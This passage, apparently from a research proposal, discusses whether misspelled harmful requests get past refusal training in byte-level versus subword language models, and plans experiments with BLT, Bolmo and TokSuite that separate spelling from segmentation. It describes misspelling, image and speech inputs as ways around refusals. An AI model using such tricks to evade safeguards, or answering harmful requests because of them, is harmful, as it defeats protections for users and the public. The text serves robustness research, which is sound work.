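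If the repeated-trial explanation is right, both models should fail on more requests as the number of misspelled versions rises, and resending the clean request equally often should produce much of the same increase. If the byte model's failures grew more slowly than the other model's under misspelling but not under resending, the way it reads text would be affecting each misspelled attempt's chance of success.

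A byte model would probably still fail at least sometimes, because it has to combine letters into words before it can recognize what a request is about, and it learns to do so mostly from correctly spelled text. If its refusal training contains only correct spelling, it isn't trained to connect the slightly different internal state that "gardne" produces with a refusal. Misspellings defeated character-based translation systems, and requests in images and speech got past refusal, even though there were no subwords to break up in either case. *TokSuite* also found no advantage for bytes on English typos, although it measured accuracy on simple questions, which may be a poor guide to refusal.

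### Suitable models

The *TokSuite* models are the best matched, but with a billion parameters they may be too small to give convincing answers to harmful requests.

Bolmo offers a larger pair. Minixhofer and colleagues gave a copy of Olmo 3 the same additional training data as the byte-level version, so the two models share nearly all of their history. They also found a way to give the byte-level model instruction tuning without training it again. For each weight in the large network, they computed

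new byte weight = byte weight + (tuned subword weight − original subword weight).

This raised Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, compared with 66.9 for the tuned subword model. Refusal training might carry over the same way, so both models would have learned from identical data. But refusing is a different behavior from following instructions, and the method does not always work, so the experimenter would first need to confirm that the byte model refuses correctly spelled harmful requests.

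Bolmo's copied boundaries and token vectors would weaken the test, because a failure could still come from segmentation. The vectors are easy to leave out, since a larger encoder generally performs as well without them, according to Minixhofer and colleagues. The boundaries could follow the spaces between words instead, so that a misspelling inside a word would never move them. Pagnoni and colleagues trained a version of BLT with patches that follow spaces, and it averaged 58.0 percent on seven clean benchmarks, compared with 60.0 for the subword model and 61.1 for BLT with its usual patches.

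The mixed models that Zheng and colleagues trained on code may allow an even closer comparison. One version can read the same input as either tokens or bytes, so an experimenter could compare the two formats using the same weights. The refusal training would have to use both formats. If it used only tokens, a failure on bytes might mean that refusal hadn't carried over to bytes, whatever the spelling. This method would need a chat model, though, and most of the evidence for it comes from code.

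BLT would also allow an experiment that is impossible with ordinary BPE. A separate model places the patch boundaries, so an experimenter could replace them by hand and change spelling and segmentation independently. The four versions below use the boundaries from the invented example.

| | Boundaries of the clean word | Boundaries of the misspelled word |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean spelling** | [garden] | [garde, n] |
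| **Misspelled** | [gardne] | [gardn, e] |

The bottom left version has the wrong letters but the original segmentation. If a BLT model with refusal training answered harmful requests in that version about as often as in the bottom right one, the moved boundaries would contribute little. If it answered them mainly in the right-hand column, segmentation would matter even in a model that reads bytes. BLT seems to tolerate changed boundaries reasonably well. When Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 after training, which produces more and shorter patches, BLT's scores improved.
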